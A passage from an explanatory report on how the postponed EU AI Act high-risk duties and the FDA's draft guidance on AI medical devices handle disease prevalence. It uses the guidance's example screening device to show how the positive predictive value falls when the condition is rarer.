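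These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

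A system already on the market when the new duties start to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A change in the population it classifies is not a change in design, so an old classifier could be used on a very different class mix and remain exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

More detailed rules could still settle the question of prevalence. The amended Act provides for European Commission guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15. Technical standards are also being developed, and a provider who follows them is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared so far.

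The US FDA published nonbinding draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made the final version a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

The draft recommends that labelling describe the test data and the device's performance, including results for important subgroups and for each threshold that users can select. It also recommends confidence intervals for all estimates. Its examples of suitable metrics include the AUC, sensitivity, specificity, PPV, NPV, likelihood ratios and the counts in a confusion matrix, but not prevalence. Readers can calculate the study's prevalence from the counts if the manufacturer chooses to provide them.

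When safe use depends on monitoring by the user, the draft recommends that labelling describe the tools for tracking performance and explain how to use them. Its suggested model card, a short summary of a model and its limits, has room for local validation and continued monitoring. The FDA also warns that telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it, which fits the results of Li and colleagues' second experiment. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers planned updates, is already final. Such a plan lets a manufacturer obtain advance approval for specified changes, which might include new thresholds for sites with a different prevalence.

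An example in the draft shows both good and bad practice. An imaginary device screens for "Disease X" using recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%. The plain-language explanation uses natural frequencies and assumes a prevalence of 20%, so the device correctly flags 168 of 1,000 patients and wrongly flags 136. But the model card, which users are more likely to read, gives a PPV of 55.3% (confidence interval 54.1% to 56.4%) without mentioning the prevalence.

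At a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, the PPV would be 21%, far outside that interval. The disease is probably rarer among people who come for screening than in the imaginary study, which included only patients who had also had a heart ultrasound. Doctors usually order those scans when they suspect a problem. The study also required the lower confidence limit for the PPV to be at least 50%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the device would miss that requirement wherever the prevalence was below about 17%, so whether it passed depended partly on which patients the researchers had chosen.
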